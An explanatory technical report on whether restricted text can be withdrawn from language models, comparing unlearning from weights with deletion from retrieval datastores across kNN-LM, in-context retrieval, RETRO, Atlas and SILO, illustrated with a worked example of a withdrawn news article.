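# Retrieval datastores as revocable knowledge for language models

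## Storing knowledge in weights or in a datastore

A retrieval datastore is an external collection of text, vectors or facts that a language model consults while it runs. Its operator can add, change or delete entries without retraining the model. The model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Without a datastore, it relies on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call the knowledge held in the weights parametric knowledge. In this report, a "dense model" is a language model that answers from its weights alone. Elsewhere the term usually means a model that uses all its weights for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some. Both senses are unrelated to "dense retrieval", which is search by vectors. *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (Min,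 Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer, 2025) uses the name nonparametric language models for systems that combine weights with a datastore. The best-known kind is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which puts retrieved passages into the model's input.

Where knowledge is stored matters most for restricted text, which is text that someone may later want to withdraw or limit because of copyright, a licence, privacy or the harm it could do. For example, a regional paper reports that a hospital has suspended a named surgeon, and a company licenses the paper's archive for its question-answering assistant. Two years later, the publisher withdraws the article and asks the company to do the same. How hard that is depends on whether the article went into the model's weights or into a datastore.

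### Why text is hard to remove from weights

Suppose the article was part of the training data. At each training step, the training program takes a batch of text, about two million tokens for Pythia, a family of open research models. It has the model predict every token, measures the error, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error, and applies all the changes at once. A 600-word article makes up less than a thousandth of such a batch, and many thousands of other steps change the same weights for other texts. Nothing in the finished model corresponds to the article the way a database row would.

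Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced memorisation in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then attributed changes in the model's error on each passage to particular weights and training texts. The contributions came from across the network and peaked in the lower layers. Training on other text constantly eroded the model's memory of passages it had learned from many copies, so those passages needed the repetition. The model also retained some passages that occurred five times or fewer, because updates from other text mostly didn't affect them. The weights can therefore store an article word for word even if only a handful of web pages carried it.

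In one of their experiments, however, setting a very small number of well-chosen weights to zero almost eliminated verbatim recall of the sampled passages, while the error on other text rose only slightly. If that held generally, removal might only require finding the right few weights. But the experiment sampled just 64 memorised passages and tested only exact wording, and the paper leaves open what else the change does to the model. A model that can no longer recite the article may still produce the surgeon's name and the word "suspended". *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes the memory of a whole paragraph as distributed over many triggers, which are entangled with the model's general language ability.

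The usual standard for removal is a comparison with a model that never saw the text. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set it out formally. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget (here every copy of the article), and R what is left of D without F. Training involves chance, so training on R yields a probability distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning means that the edited model θ′ follows the same distribution as a model θ_R trained on R. Approximate unlearning allows a gap of at most τ between the two distributions:

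Dist(L(θ′), L(θ_R)) ≤ τ

A popular version borrows from differential privacy. For every set S of possible outcomes it requires

Pr[θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality with θ′ and θ_R exchanged. When ε and δ are small, an observer who receives one of the two models can hardly tell which it is.

Retraining from scratch on R meets the exact standard by construction, but the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. Publishers also send their withdrawals on different days, so the developer may have to retrain repeatedly. A less expensive exact method is to divide the data into shards and later retrain only what depended on the affected shard. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer has to choose such a procedure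 before training begins, so it can't be used on a model already trained without it.

That leaves approximate methods, which adjust the trained weights, for instance by further training that makes the article's text less likely. Some of these methods come with proofs, but Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all of the proofs concern simpler models such as classifiers. According to *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), the lightweight methods for language models carry no formal guarantee, and researchers typically judge them by empirical scores alone. *SoK* (2025), another survey, adds that true removal often means changing all the weights, which may damage the model. Many developers settle for suppression, which makes the unwanted output unlikely without establishing what the weights still contain. Yoon and colleagues collect evidence that suppression is fragile. Models have reproduced supposedly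 forgotten content after a paraphrased question, a little further training, or merely having their weights stored at lower numerical precision.

Making a model refuse every question about the surgeon is also the wrong goal. If other newspapers covered the suspension, a model retrained without the withdrawn article could still answer questions about the suspension. A model that refuses those questions differs from the retrained model, so it fails the formal test even though it discloses nothing.

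### What a datastore holds

Now suppose the article never entered training and the company keeps it in a datastore. An ingestion program cuts the text into chunks, passages short enough to fit into the model's input. An encoder, also a trained network, turns each chunk into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Similar texts get vectors that are close together. When a user asks whether the hospital has ever disciplined a doctor, the encoder embeds the question too. The question's vector should be close to those of the article's chunks, even though the question shares few words with them.

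Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored vectors closest to a query, and the index is the data structure that makes this search fast. One common design, HNSW, is a graph with several layers. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how HNSW links each vector to its approximate nearest neighbours, and how a search starts in the sparse upper layers and follows the links down towards the query. Because the search skips most of the collection, it can miss a close match. Some datastores don't use embeddings and instead rank passages by the words they share with the query.

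Researchers often measure what a store adds by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software material scored 23.3 on news articles by itself and 8.0 with a store of articles from the same collection.

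### The path of one article

The company first receives the article as a file. The file usually stays where it was after the ingestion program reads it, and the nightly backup copies it. The text is then split into chunks, which often overlap so that no sentence loses its context. One of the SILO designs uses blocks of 1,024 tokens that start every 512, which puts most sentences into two blocks. An operator who deletes one chunk that names the surgeon may therefore leave the name in the next.

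An embedding can itself serve as a copy of the text it encodes. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) describes an attack that reads vectors from a database's files after deletion and rebuilds text from them. The attack is possible because vector databases typically use soft deletion, which marks an entry so that searches skip it but leaves its data on disk.

The article leaves two further traces in the index. When HNSW adds the article's vector, it links the vector to its neighbours and may rearrange the neighbours' own links. Removing the identifier later does not generally restore the graph that would have formed without the article. Searches may also keep using the vector after deletion. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) found that the built-in filter in one widely used HNSW index kept deleted entries out of the results but did not reduce the number of distance computations, so queries still passed through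 vectors that no user could retrieve.

When a question matches a stored passage, the system copies the passage into the model's input, and the model generates an answer that quotes or paraphrases it. The system may cache the passage and answer for the next user who asks the same question. Somebody may include the answer in a report and file it in the same datastore, where it becomes a new document with its own chunks and embeddings. An assistant with long-term memory may also save a summary of the conversation. The log records the question, the answer, and often the full passage. If the company later trains a model on its logs, the passage's content enters the weights.

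Some documents reveal the article's content even though they were not derived from it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, planted 456 secrets in long simulated conversations, along with ordinary remarks from which a reader could infer each secret. They then deleted the messages that stated the secrets and everything the system had derived from those messages. In a store that keeps every message verbatim, this reduced the share of secrets the assistant could recover through its own search from 91–95% to 57–60%, depending on the model. When given the surviving remarks directly, the same models recovered 96–99%. The researchers wrote the conversations to make this inference possible, so the figures do not measure how often it happens in ordinary archives. But a reader might also infer the fact about the surgeon from a staff rota and a notice about cancelled operations. Deleting entries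 from a store is therefore better suited to withdrawing an article than to withdrawing a fact.

### Three meanings of "revoked"

The publisher's request to withdraw the article could ask for any of three results.

Access removal means the system no longer returns or reads the deleted entry. The assistant stops citing the article, and no passage from it reaches the model's input. On a strict reading, a system does not meet even this standard if its index still compares queries with the article's vector.

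Influence removal means that the system behaves as if it had never held the entry. This is the retraining standard applied to a datastore. Mukkuzhi and colleagues define nearly the same standard, which they call semantic erasure. It requires that, for the relevant queries, the results after deletion be statistically indistinguishable from those of a store that never contained the record. The surgeon may still appear in the answers if he would have appeared without the entry.

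Physical erasure means removing every copy of the entry, and every vector from which someone could rebuild it, from disks, backups and logs. A user cannot check this by asking the assistant questions.

Influence removal and physical erasure each entail access removal, but neither entails the other. Suppose the company marks the article's chunks as deleted. Searches skip them, and access removal is complete if the search no longer touches the vectors. But the text is still on disk, and a digest of hospital news that the assistant wrote from the article still names the surgeon. If the company then deletes the digest, clears the caches and builds a new index from the remaining documents, the assistant may behave exactly as if the article had never arrived, but last month's backup still contains the full article.

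The article can also keep affecting the system after every copy is gone. Suppose the company destroys every file, vector, log and backup that contains it, but a year earlier had tuned its encoder on pairs of user questions and matching passages, some of them from the article. The encoder still maps certain questions to slightly different vectors than it otherwise would, which changes the rankings.

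Organisations have trouble with erasure even outside language models. The European Union's joint board of data protection authorities, EDPB (2026), reported on an inquiry into the right to erasure to which 764 data controllers responded. It noted that some of them relied on ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting data. *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs* (2026), MLex's news summary of the report, lists deleting data from backups among the main difficulties.

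### The condition

Min and colleagues claim that text removed from SILO's datastore "is guaranteed not to contribute to any model predictions". This holds only if the weights were not also trained on the restricted text, a condition their design tries to meet. If the surgeon's article was in the web crawl used to train the model, deleting it from the datastore does not remove what the weights learned from it, and the company still has to retrain the model or use approximate unlearning. ULD, the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, notes in a slide of *RAG-Systeme* (2025) that adding retrieval does not reduce the information already in the language model. DSK (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, likewise holds that retrieval does not change the legal assessment of the model's training. It does identify an indirect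 benefit, since an operator with a good datastore can often use a model trained on less data, from which less personal data may be extractable.

The condition applies to the encoder as well as the language model, and to syndicated copies and long quotations on other sites as well as the publisher's own page. A company that licenses a general-purpose model usually has no access to the training data, so it cannot check for itself whether the condition is met.

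## How kNN-LM, in-context retrieval and RETRO use stored text

How a system uses its datastore affects whether it can meet this condition and how much work a deletion takes. kNN-LM uses the datastore at the end of the computation to adjust the model's prediction. In-context retrieval adds stored passages to the model's input. RETRO uses retrieved text during the computation, in some of the network's layers.

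All three methods build on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted average of information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

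### kNN-LM

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) hypothesised in *Generalization through Memorization* that a model can recognise two similar contexts more easily than it can predict what follows them. An English speaker who can't name a single Dickens novel can still tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have the same continuations. Their system, kNN-LM (for "k nearest neighbours"), finds stored contexts that resemble the current one and uses the tokens that followed them.

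To build the store, a program runs a trained model once over a collection of text. At each position i, it saves a key and a value. The key is f(c_i), the vector that the model computes for the preceding text c_i, and the value is the next token, w_i. Khandelwal and colleagues compared six points in the model's last layer from which to take the vector, and chose the one that gave the lowest perplexity. Each key was a vector of 1,024 numbers.

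If the withdrawn article about the surgeon mentions that he trained in Geneva, one pair has the value "Geneva" and a key that represents the text before it. A 600-word article is roughly 800 tokens, so it produces roughly 800 pairs, and the operator has to find and delete all of them. The pairs also amount to a copy of the article, because reading their values in the order they were saved reproduces its text.

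To predict the next token for a new context x, the model computes f(x) and its own distribution p_LM(y | x), where y is any token in the vocabulary. The system then searches for the k keys closest to f(x). Khandelwal and colleagues set k to 1,024. To speed up the search, they grouped the keys into 4,096 clusters and searched only the 32 clusters closest to f(x).

The neighbours define a second distribution. Each neighbour gets the weight exp(−d), where d is the distance between its key and f(x). The system adds up the weights of all neighbours with the same value and divides by the total, so that

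p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(k_i, f(x))), summed over the neighbours (k_i, v_i) with v_i = y

A token that is not the value of any neighbour gets zero. A neighbour at distance 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one at distance 2, and one at distance 10 hardly counts at all. The final step mixes the two distributions:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the store. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned it on validation text. The best value was 0.25 when the store held the model's own training text and 0.65 when it held text of a different kind. The best value also rose as the store grew. Min and colleagues use the same method in SILO, but they print the first formula without the exponential, which, read literally, would favour the most distant neighbours. They also use λ for the weight of the model, so λ in one paper corresponds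 to 1 − λ in the other.

### A deletion in kNN-LM

Suppose the context is "Before he joined the hospital, the surgeon trained in" and the search returns three neighbours: "Geneva" from the withdrawn article at distance 1, "Geneva" from another newspaper's reworded version at distance 2, and "Vienna" from a profile of a different doctor, also at distance 2. No other entry is nearby. The store has weight 0.25, and the model alone gives Geneva a probability of 0.05.

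The three weights are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and again 0.135, which add up to 0.639. Geneva's share is (0.368 + 0.135) / 0.639 ≈ 0.79. The system therefore gives Geneva 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23. The same calculation after each deletion gives:

| Entries in the store | Store alone: Geneva | Store alone: Vienna | Whole system: Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Without the article's entry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
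| Without either Geneva entry | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Deleting only the withdrawn article leaves Geneva at 0.16, because the other newspaper's version still supports it. Deleting both versions leaves 0.04, which comes entirely from the weights (0.75 × 0.05). This is slightly lower than the 0.05 that the model would give with no store attached, because the store still contributes a quarter of the final distribution, and that quarter now goes entirely to Vienna. Deleting a correct entry may therefore make a wrong answer more likely, though a store that never held the Geneva entries would have had the same effect.

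For a given context, deleting entries leaves p_LM unchanged, so under the formula it can change any token's probability by at most λ. This limit applies to one prediction at a time, so a deletion that changes the first word can still lead to a different sentence.

When an entry is deleted from a real store, another would move up to fill the list of neighbours. The effect of the deletion then depends on how many entries support the same token, as two examples from Khandelwal and colleagues show. In one, the context ends with "as Micaela in Bizet's" and the next word is "Carmen". The store alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624 and the model alone gave it 0.167, which combine to about 0.28 at λ = 0.25. A sentence about operas that Mahler brought to a theatre supplied 0.356 of the store's distribution. Without that sentence, the system would still give "Carmen" about 0.23 (ignoring the distant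 entry that would replace it), because other stored passages also name the opera. In the other example, nearly all of the store's distribution (0.998) came from a single sentence about a rugby captain.

These calculations assume that the deleted text did not affect p_LM. But in the paper's main experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues built the store from the same 103 million tokens of Wikipedia they had used to train the model, so the model that gave "Carmen" 0.167 had trained on the Mahler sentence. If the model in the Geneva example had learned the fact well enough to give it 0.9 without the store, the system would still give it 0.68 after both deletions. The model also computed the store's keys, so its training on the deleted text influenced the keys of every other entry.

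The method does not require this overlap. In another experiment in the same paper, a model trained on Wikipedia used a store of books. In a separate one, the model was trained on 100 million tokens and the store held about 3 billion, so the model had not been trained on most of the stored text. The researchers wanted to show that a store could replace additional training, and their paper does not discuss withdrawal. But these experiments already separated training text from stored text, as SILO later did for legal reasons.

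They also tested whether the model's weights could replace the store. They trained a model without dropout, a technique that discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, until it predicted every token of its training text correctly. Mixing this model's predictions with the original model's improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. The network could memorise the text, but doing so did not produce vectors that worked well for new contexts.

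### In-context retrieval

In-context retrieval changes only the model's input. It is the simplest form of RAG, and the company's question-answering assistant uses it, placing the best-matching chunks before the user's question.

*In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) describes the basic version, for a model that continues any text. Let x_<i be the tokens so far and R(x_<i) the passage that the search returns for them. The system predicts the next token from

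p(x_i | [R(x_<i); x_<i])

where the square brackets join the passage and the text into one string. The weights stay as they were. If the string is too long for the model, the system drops tokens from the beginning of the user's text and keeps the passage.

Searching before every token would be slow, so many systems search at intervals. *FlashBack* (2024), which builds on this method, describes two settings, a stride s and a query length ℓ. With s = 16 and ℓ = 32, the system searches again after every 16 tokens and uses the latest 32 as its query. If an operator deletes an entry while the system is writing, the next search no longer returns it. But sentences the model has already based on that entry remain in the input and can affect the rest of the answer.

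The search can work with or without a trained encoder. Min and colleagues used BM25, a formula that scores passages by the query words they contain, and note that it had outperformed embedding search in earlier tests. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, used embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which they picked from four candidate encoders because it found the most relevant passages. Their system joins the top five passages and places them before the question. With BM25, the language model is the only trained network that could have learned from the restricted text.

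If the assistant uses the top five passages and the operator deletes one of them, the article about the surgeon, the sixth-ranked passage replaces it in the input. That passage may be the other newspaper's version, and then the answer hardly changes. If it is irrelevant, the model answers from its weights or outputs "I don't know."

In-context retrieval has no equivalent of λ. The passage passes through the same layers as the question, and the output doesn't split into a part from the store and a part from the weights. One retrieved sentence can raise the probability of "Geneva" from almost zero to almost one, or the model may give the answer it learned in training despite the passage. The operator can see which passages entered the input, but not how much each contributed to the answer.

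*REPLUG* (2023) describes a variant that makes the contributions easier to separate. Its system puts each of the k retrieved documents in front of the user's text separately, runs the model k times, and averages the results:

p(y | x) = Σ λ(d, x) · p(y | d ∘ x), summed over the retrieved documents d

Here d ∘ x is the document followed by the text, and the weight λ(d, x) depends on how similar the two are. Each document now has its own term, which disappears when the operator deletes the document. The other documents' weights then change to make up the difference, and a new document may enter the sum. The original purpose was to use more documents than fit into the model's input at once. The method requires k runs of the model. Min and colleagues tried ten text blocks with equal weights and got lower perplexity, but decided that the improvement did not justify the extra time.

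Because the method doesn't change the model's weights, an operator can use it with almost any trained model, including one available only through a provider's interface. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by training their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion weights. They built some stores from text held out of training and others from text the models had already seen. Withdrawing text completely requires that the model was never trained on it, which is true only of the held-out stores.

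### RETRO

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, which has additional layers for retrieved text. Its database divides documents into chunks of 64 tokens, or about 50 words. The key for a chunk N is the average of the vectors that BERT, an older public encoder, computes for the chunk's tokens. The value is N together with its continuation F, the next 64 tokens of the same document.

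Borgeaud and colleagues kept the BERT encoder's weights fixed during training. If they had trained the encoder along with the model, they would have had to recompute the keys for the whole database repeatedly. With fixed keys, they could find the neighbours for all the training text in advance and save them with the training data. Anyone handling an erasure request therefore needs to check the saved neighbours too.

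RETRO also splits the text that it processes into 64-token chunks, so an input of 2,048 tokens has 32. For each chunk, it retrieves the k database entries whose keys are closest to the chunk's own BERT vector. RETRO uses these neighbours to help predict the following chunk, because the search can only begin once a chunk is complete. It therefore predicts the first chunk without retrieved text. The continuation is useful because it shows how a similar passage went on. If a user's text describes the hospital's announcement, N might be the opening of the withdrawn article and F the sentence that names the surgeon.

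The retrieved text reaches the model in two steps. First, a small additional transformer turns each neighbour into a set of vectors. It can take the current chunk into account, so the same neighbour may get different vectors in different contexts. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), which reimplemented RETRO, explains that the system encodes the neighbours separately because the computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

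The second step is chunked cross-attention. Ordinary attention connects a token with earlier tokens of the same text, whereas cross-attention connects it with the vectors of another text, here the neighbours. Take a token with vector h in the chunk that the model is predicting, and let y_1, y_2, … be the vectors of the neighbours of the previous chunk. Three matrices that the model learned in training turn h into a query q, and each y_j into a key k_j and a value v_j. The operation then computes

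a_j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ exp(q · k_m), summed over all m

and adds Σ a_j v_j to h. In the models that Borgeaud and colleagues trained, this happens in every third layer, starting with the sixth.

Like the neighbour weights in kNN-LM, the weights a_j are exponentials divided by their sum. But kNN-LM uses its weights to average over tokens at the output, where an operator can read off each entry's share. RETRO averages vectors inside the network, and later layers transform the result. Ordinary attention also carries information from one chunk to the next, so an entry retrieved for the third chunk can still affect the thirtieth, even if no later search returns it.

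An 800-token article fills 13 chunks in a RETRO database, compared with 800 entries in kNN-LM. Deleting the chunks takes some care because every chunk except the first belongs to two entries, as N in its own and as F in the one before. If the database stores the text of both N and F in each entry, an operator who deletes only the entry for the chunk that names the surgeon leaves his name in the preceding entry. An implementation that stores the text once and looks up continuations when needed avoids this problem.

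The original RETRO was trained on the same text it stored. Borgeaud and colleagues drew both the training text and the database from MassiveText, a collection of more than 5 trillion tokens from web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code. For each training text, they excluded neighbours from the same document so that the model couldn't copy the answer. Training could still put information from that document into the weights, and the researchers report that RETRO without retrieval performs only slightly worse than an ordinary transformer.

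A document that appears only in the database can still affect the weights if the model retrieves it during training, because the model uses it to make predictions and training adjusts the weights according to the errors. To prevent this, the developer has to keep restricted text out of both the training sequences and the database until training is over. The text can be added afterwards because a finished RETRO model can use a different database. Borgeaud and colleagues trained with 600 billion tokens in the database and tested with 1.75 trillion.

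### Atlas and its replaceable index

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, measured what happens when an operator replaces an entire datastore. Atlas adds retrieved passages to the input, as in-context retrieval does, but its developers trained the model to use them. An encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, and a decoder attends to all the encoded passages at once as it writes the answer.

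For their test, Izacard and colleagues collected questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020. For example, the footballer Theo Walcott played for Arsenal in 2017 and for Everton in 2020. They trained one version of Atlas on 248 of these questions with the 2017 answers, and another with the 2020 answers. They then gave both versions 806 other questions, once with a 2017 index of Wikipedia and once with a 2020 index, without retraining them in between. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each version gave the 2017 answer and the 2020 answer.

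| Answers used in training | Wikipedia index | 2017 answer | 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 |

Replacing Atlas's index changed most of its answers. A T5 model without retrieval had no index to replace, and it got only 12.1% of the 2017 questions right after training on the 2017 answers. So the facts that Atlas takes mostly from the store could be updated by changing files.

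Replacing the index did not remove every old answer. With the 2020 index, the version trained on 2017 answers still gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of the questions. Some of these answers could come from the new index, since a 2020 Wikipedia article may still mention a player's former club. But the version trained on 2020 answers used the same index and gave the 2017 answer to only 3.5%. The difference of almost seven points must come from the training, so replacing only the index would not remove it. The test questions were not used in training, so the weights may have acquired a general preference for older answers rather than particular facts.

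Atlas also differs from RETRO in how its retriever learns. For each training question, the program measures how probable the correct answer becomes with each retrieved passage, then adjusts the retriever to rank the most helpful passages higher. This trains the retriever on the passages in the store, much as the company in the earlier example tuned its encoder on the surgeon's article. It also makes the stored embeddings out of date, because they come from an earlier version of the encoder. Izacard and colleagues calculated that recomputing the embeddings of 37 million Wikipedia passages every 1,000 training steps adds about 30% to the computation needed for training. Freezing the document encoder and training only the query encoder keeps the index valid, but the query encoder still learns from stored text.

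The Atlas paper also removed passages to check whether leaked test questions had inflated the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Some MMLU questions appeared on web pages in the store. Filtering out the suspicious passages lowered the score from 56.4% to 55.8%. This removed the model's access to those passages in the store, but it could not show how a model that had never encountered the questions would score, because the index and pretraining passages came from the same collection.

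### Storage per token

kNN-LM needs by far the most space, because it saves a vector for every token. The largest stores that Min and colleagues built for SILO hold one billion vectors of 2,048 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, or two bytes, the total is

1,000,000,000 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 trillion bytes

or about 4 terabytes before compression. That is 4,096 bytes for a token whose text usually takes about four. The 800 tokens of the surgeon's article would need 3.3 megabytes of vectors for about 4 kilobytes of text.

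Compression reduces this storage considerably. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each key of 1,024 numbers to 64 bytes for the search. Min and colleagues kept only compressed versions of the vectors, at less than 2% of the original size, which would bring the 4 terabytes down to about 80 gigabytes. In their test on Wikipedia, perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.8.

Another way to save space is to store fewer vectors. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) identifies retrieval by chunk as a fundamental reason for RETRO's success, because it allows a store of trillions of tokens. With one key for every 64 tokens, RETRO's test database of 1.75 trillion tokens needs about 27 billion keys. If each key were as large as one of SILO's vectors, the keys would take about 112 terabytes uncompressed, compared with more than 7,000 terabytes for one vector per token.

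Atlas needs even less storage per token. Its uncompressed index for 37 million Wikipedia passages takes 49 gigabytes, or about 1,300 bytes per passage. Passages average 78 words, so this is roughly 13 bytes per token. Izacard and colleagues lost little accuracy when they compressed this index to 4 gigabytes and a larger one, which included web pages, from 587 gigabytes to 50. In-context retrieval with BM25 stores only the text and an index of its words, without vectors.

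The number of vectors also affects speed, since kNN-LM runs a search for every token it generates. With stores of about 205 million tokens, Min and colleagues measured 59 tokens per second for kNN-LM and 589 for in-context retrieval, compared with 1,829 for the model alone. They caution that slow disk access on their machine put both retrieval methods at a disadvantage.

### What deletion can remove in each design

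The table below compares the systems as their developers built them. The last column shows whether deletion could in principle achieve influence removal, assuming the operator deletes every entry that contains the text and rebuilds the index. A rebuild may be necessary even for kNN-LM, because Khandelwal and colleagues placed their clusters using a sample of the stored keys, which may have included a deleted key.

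Where the answer is no, it is because of the text the developer chose for training. A developer could instead train RETRO only on permissively licensed text and add the restricted documents to its database afterwards.

| System | What the store holds | Where the store acts | Text that trained the weights | Text that trained the encoder | Could deletion remove influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
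| kNN-LM, main experiment of 2019 | A vector and the next token for every position | On the output probabilities | The stored text | The stored text (the model is its own encoder) | No |
| kNN-LM in SILO | The same | On the output probabilities | Public-domain and permissively licensed text | The same text as the weights | Yes, if the training text contains no copy |
| In-context retrieval with a ready-made model | Text chunks, with embeddings or a word index | On the input | Whatever the model's developer chose, often undisclosed | Whatever the encoder's developer chose; BM25 has no encoder | Only if neither network trained on the text |
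| RETRO, as first built | 64-token chunks with their continuations, and BERT vectors as keys | In the middle layers, through cross-attention | The collection that also filled the database | BERT's own training text, fixed beforehand | No |
| Atlas | Passages of fewer than 200 words, with embeddings | On the input, with passages encoded separately | The collection that also filled the index, after T5's earlier training | The same collection, after the retriever's earlier training | No |

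## Training weights on permissive text and keeping the rest in a datastore

Min and colleagues trained SILO's weights only on text that its owners allow others to reuse, and put copyrighted and private text in a datastore. They designed it this way so that deleting an entry from the datastore could remove the text's influence on the model as well as the model's access to the text.

Training only on permissive text produces a weaker model, because freely reusable text is scarce and covers an unusual mix of subjects. Min and colleagues measured this loss and found that adding a datastore recovered about 90% of it, averaged over eight kinds of text. The average is calculated correctly, but it comes from small models, with a separate datastore for each test and a comparison model that had no datastore.

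### The Open License Corpus

The training text, which Min and colleagues call the Open License Corpus, has 228 billion tokens from 17 sources. They sorted it into three tiers by licence. The public-domain tier has 31 billion tokens, mostly American court decisions, along with out-of-copyright books. The software tier adds 68 billion tokens under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache, which require little more than including a copy of the licence. Most of this is code from GitHub, but it also includes mathematics exercises and online discussions. The attribution tier adds 129 billion tokens under licences that require credit to the author. It includes Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and most of the scientific papers.

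Min and colleagues left the attribution tier out of their main experiments because it is unclear how a language model could credit everyone whose text shaped its weights.

The table shows how the mix changes as each tier is added. The last column shows the Pile, a popular training collection that contains many copyrighted books and web pages.

| Share of tokens (%) | Public domain | Plus software tier | Plus attribution tier | The Pile |
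|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 86.2 | 27.2 | 11.9 | 9.3 |
| Code | 0 | 59.1 | 25.8 | 9.8 |
| Science | 3.8 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| Wikipedia | 0 | 0 | 16.2 | 3.7 |
| Conversation | 0 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| Books | 9.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| News | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | No separate section |
| Other web pages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Total (billions of tokens) | 31.4 | 99.6 | 228.3 | 331.9 |

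The corpus's three tiers together have more than two thirds as many tokens as the Pile, so the mix of text is a bigger problem than the size. Nearly 60% of the main model's training text is code, and only 0.2% is news.

A permissive licence also addresses only copyright. Min and colleagues did not filter personal information out of the corpus. If a patient had sued the surgeon from the withdrawn article, a court decision naming the surgeon could be in the public domain and end up in the weights.

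Licence labels can also be wrong. Min and colleagues listed the Hacker News discussions in SILO's training text under the MIT licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later and larger open corpus, objects that these discussions have no open licence. If the objection is right, the main model trained on some text that its owners could ask to withdraw, and deleting entries from the datastore would not remove that text from the model.

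### The weights without a store

Min and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.3 billion weights, one on the public-domain tier, one on the first two tiers and one on all three. Training ran for 60, 250 and 350 billion tokens respectively, including repeated passes over the text. They tripled the share of any kind of text that made up less than 5% of the mix. Their baseline was the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on the Pile with a similar amount of computation.

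They measured perplexity on 14 kinds of text. The table gives eight of them and the overall average.

| Test text | Public domain | Plus software tier | Plus attribution tier | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court documents | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Out-of-copyright books | 15.2 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| Hacker News | 38.0 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| GitHub code, mostly not permissively licensed | 13.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
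| Wikipedia | 28.9 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| News | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| Books3, mostly copyrighted books | 27.2 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Enron company emails | 18.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The models matched Pythia or came close on subjects their training text covered, but fell far behind on others. The main model's perplexity on news was almost twice Pythia's. Adding the attribution tier, which includes Wikipedia, more than doubled the training text and lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 20.3 to 11.3. Perplexity on news fell only from 23.3 to 21.2.

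To check whether coverage was the cause, the researchers counted how many words and word pairs each test text shared with the training corpus. The smaller the overlap, the further the main model fell behind Pythia, with a correlation of −0.72.

But unrelated text helped too. When Min and colleagues removed code from the main model's training text, perplexity rose from 34.7 to 46.1 on Amazon product reviews and from 21.3 to 28.8 on news. These figures are for validation text, so they differ slightly from the table. Code had supplied 59 billion of the 100 billion training tokens, and they thought perplexity probably rose because the model had less text to train on.

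### Adding a store for each kind of text

Min and colleagues tested datastores with the main model on eight kinds of text that its training had covered poorly or not at all. They built a separate datastore for each kind from the training portion of the same collection, so the system searched other news articles in the news test and other Enron emails in the email test. They also tuned kNN-LM's settings, including the number of neighbours and the weight given to the datastore, on validation text from each collection.

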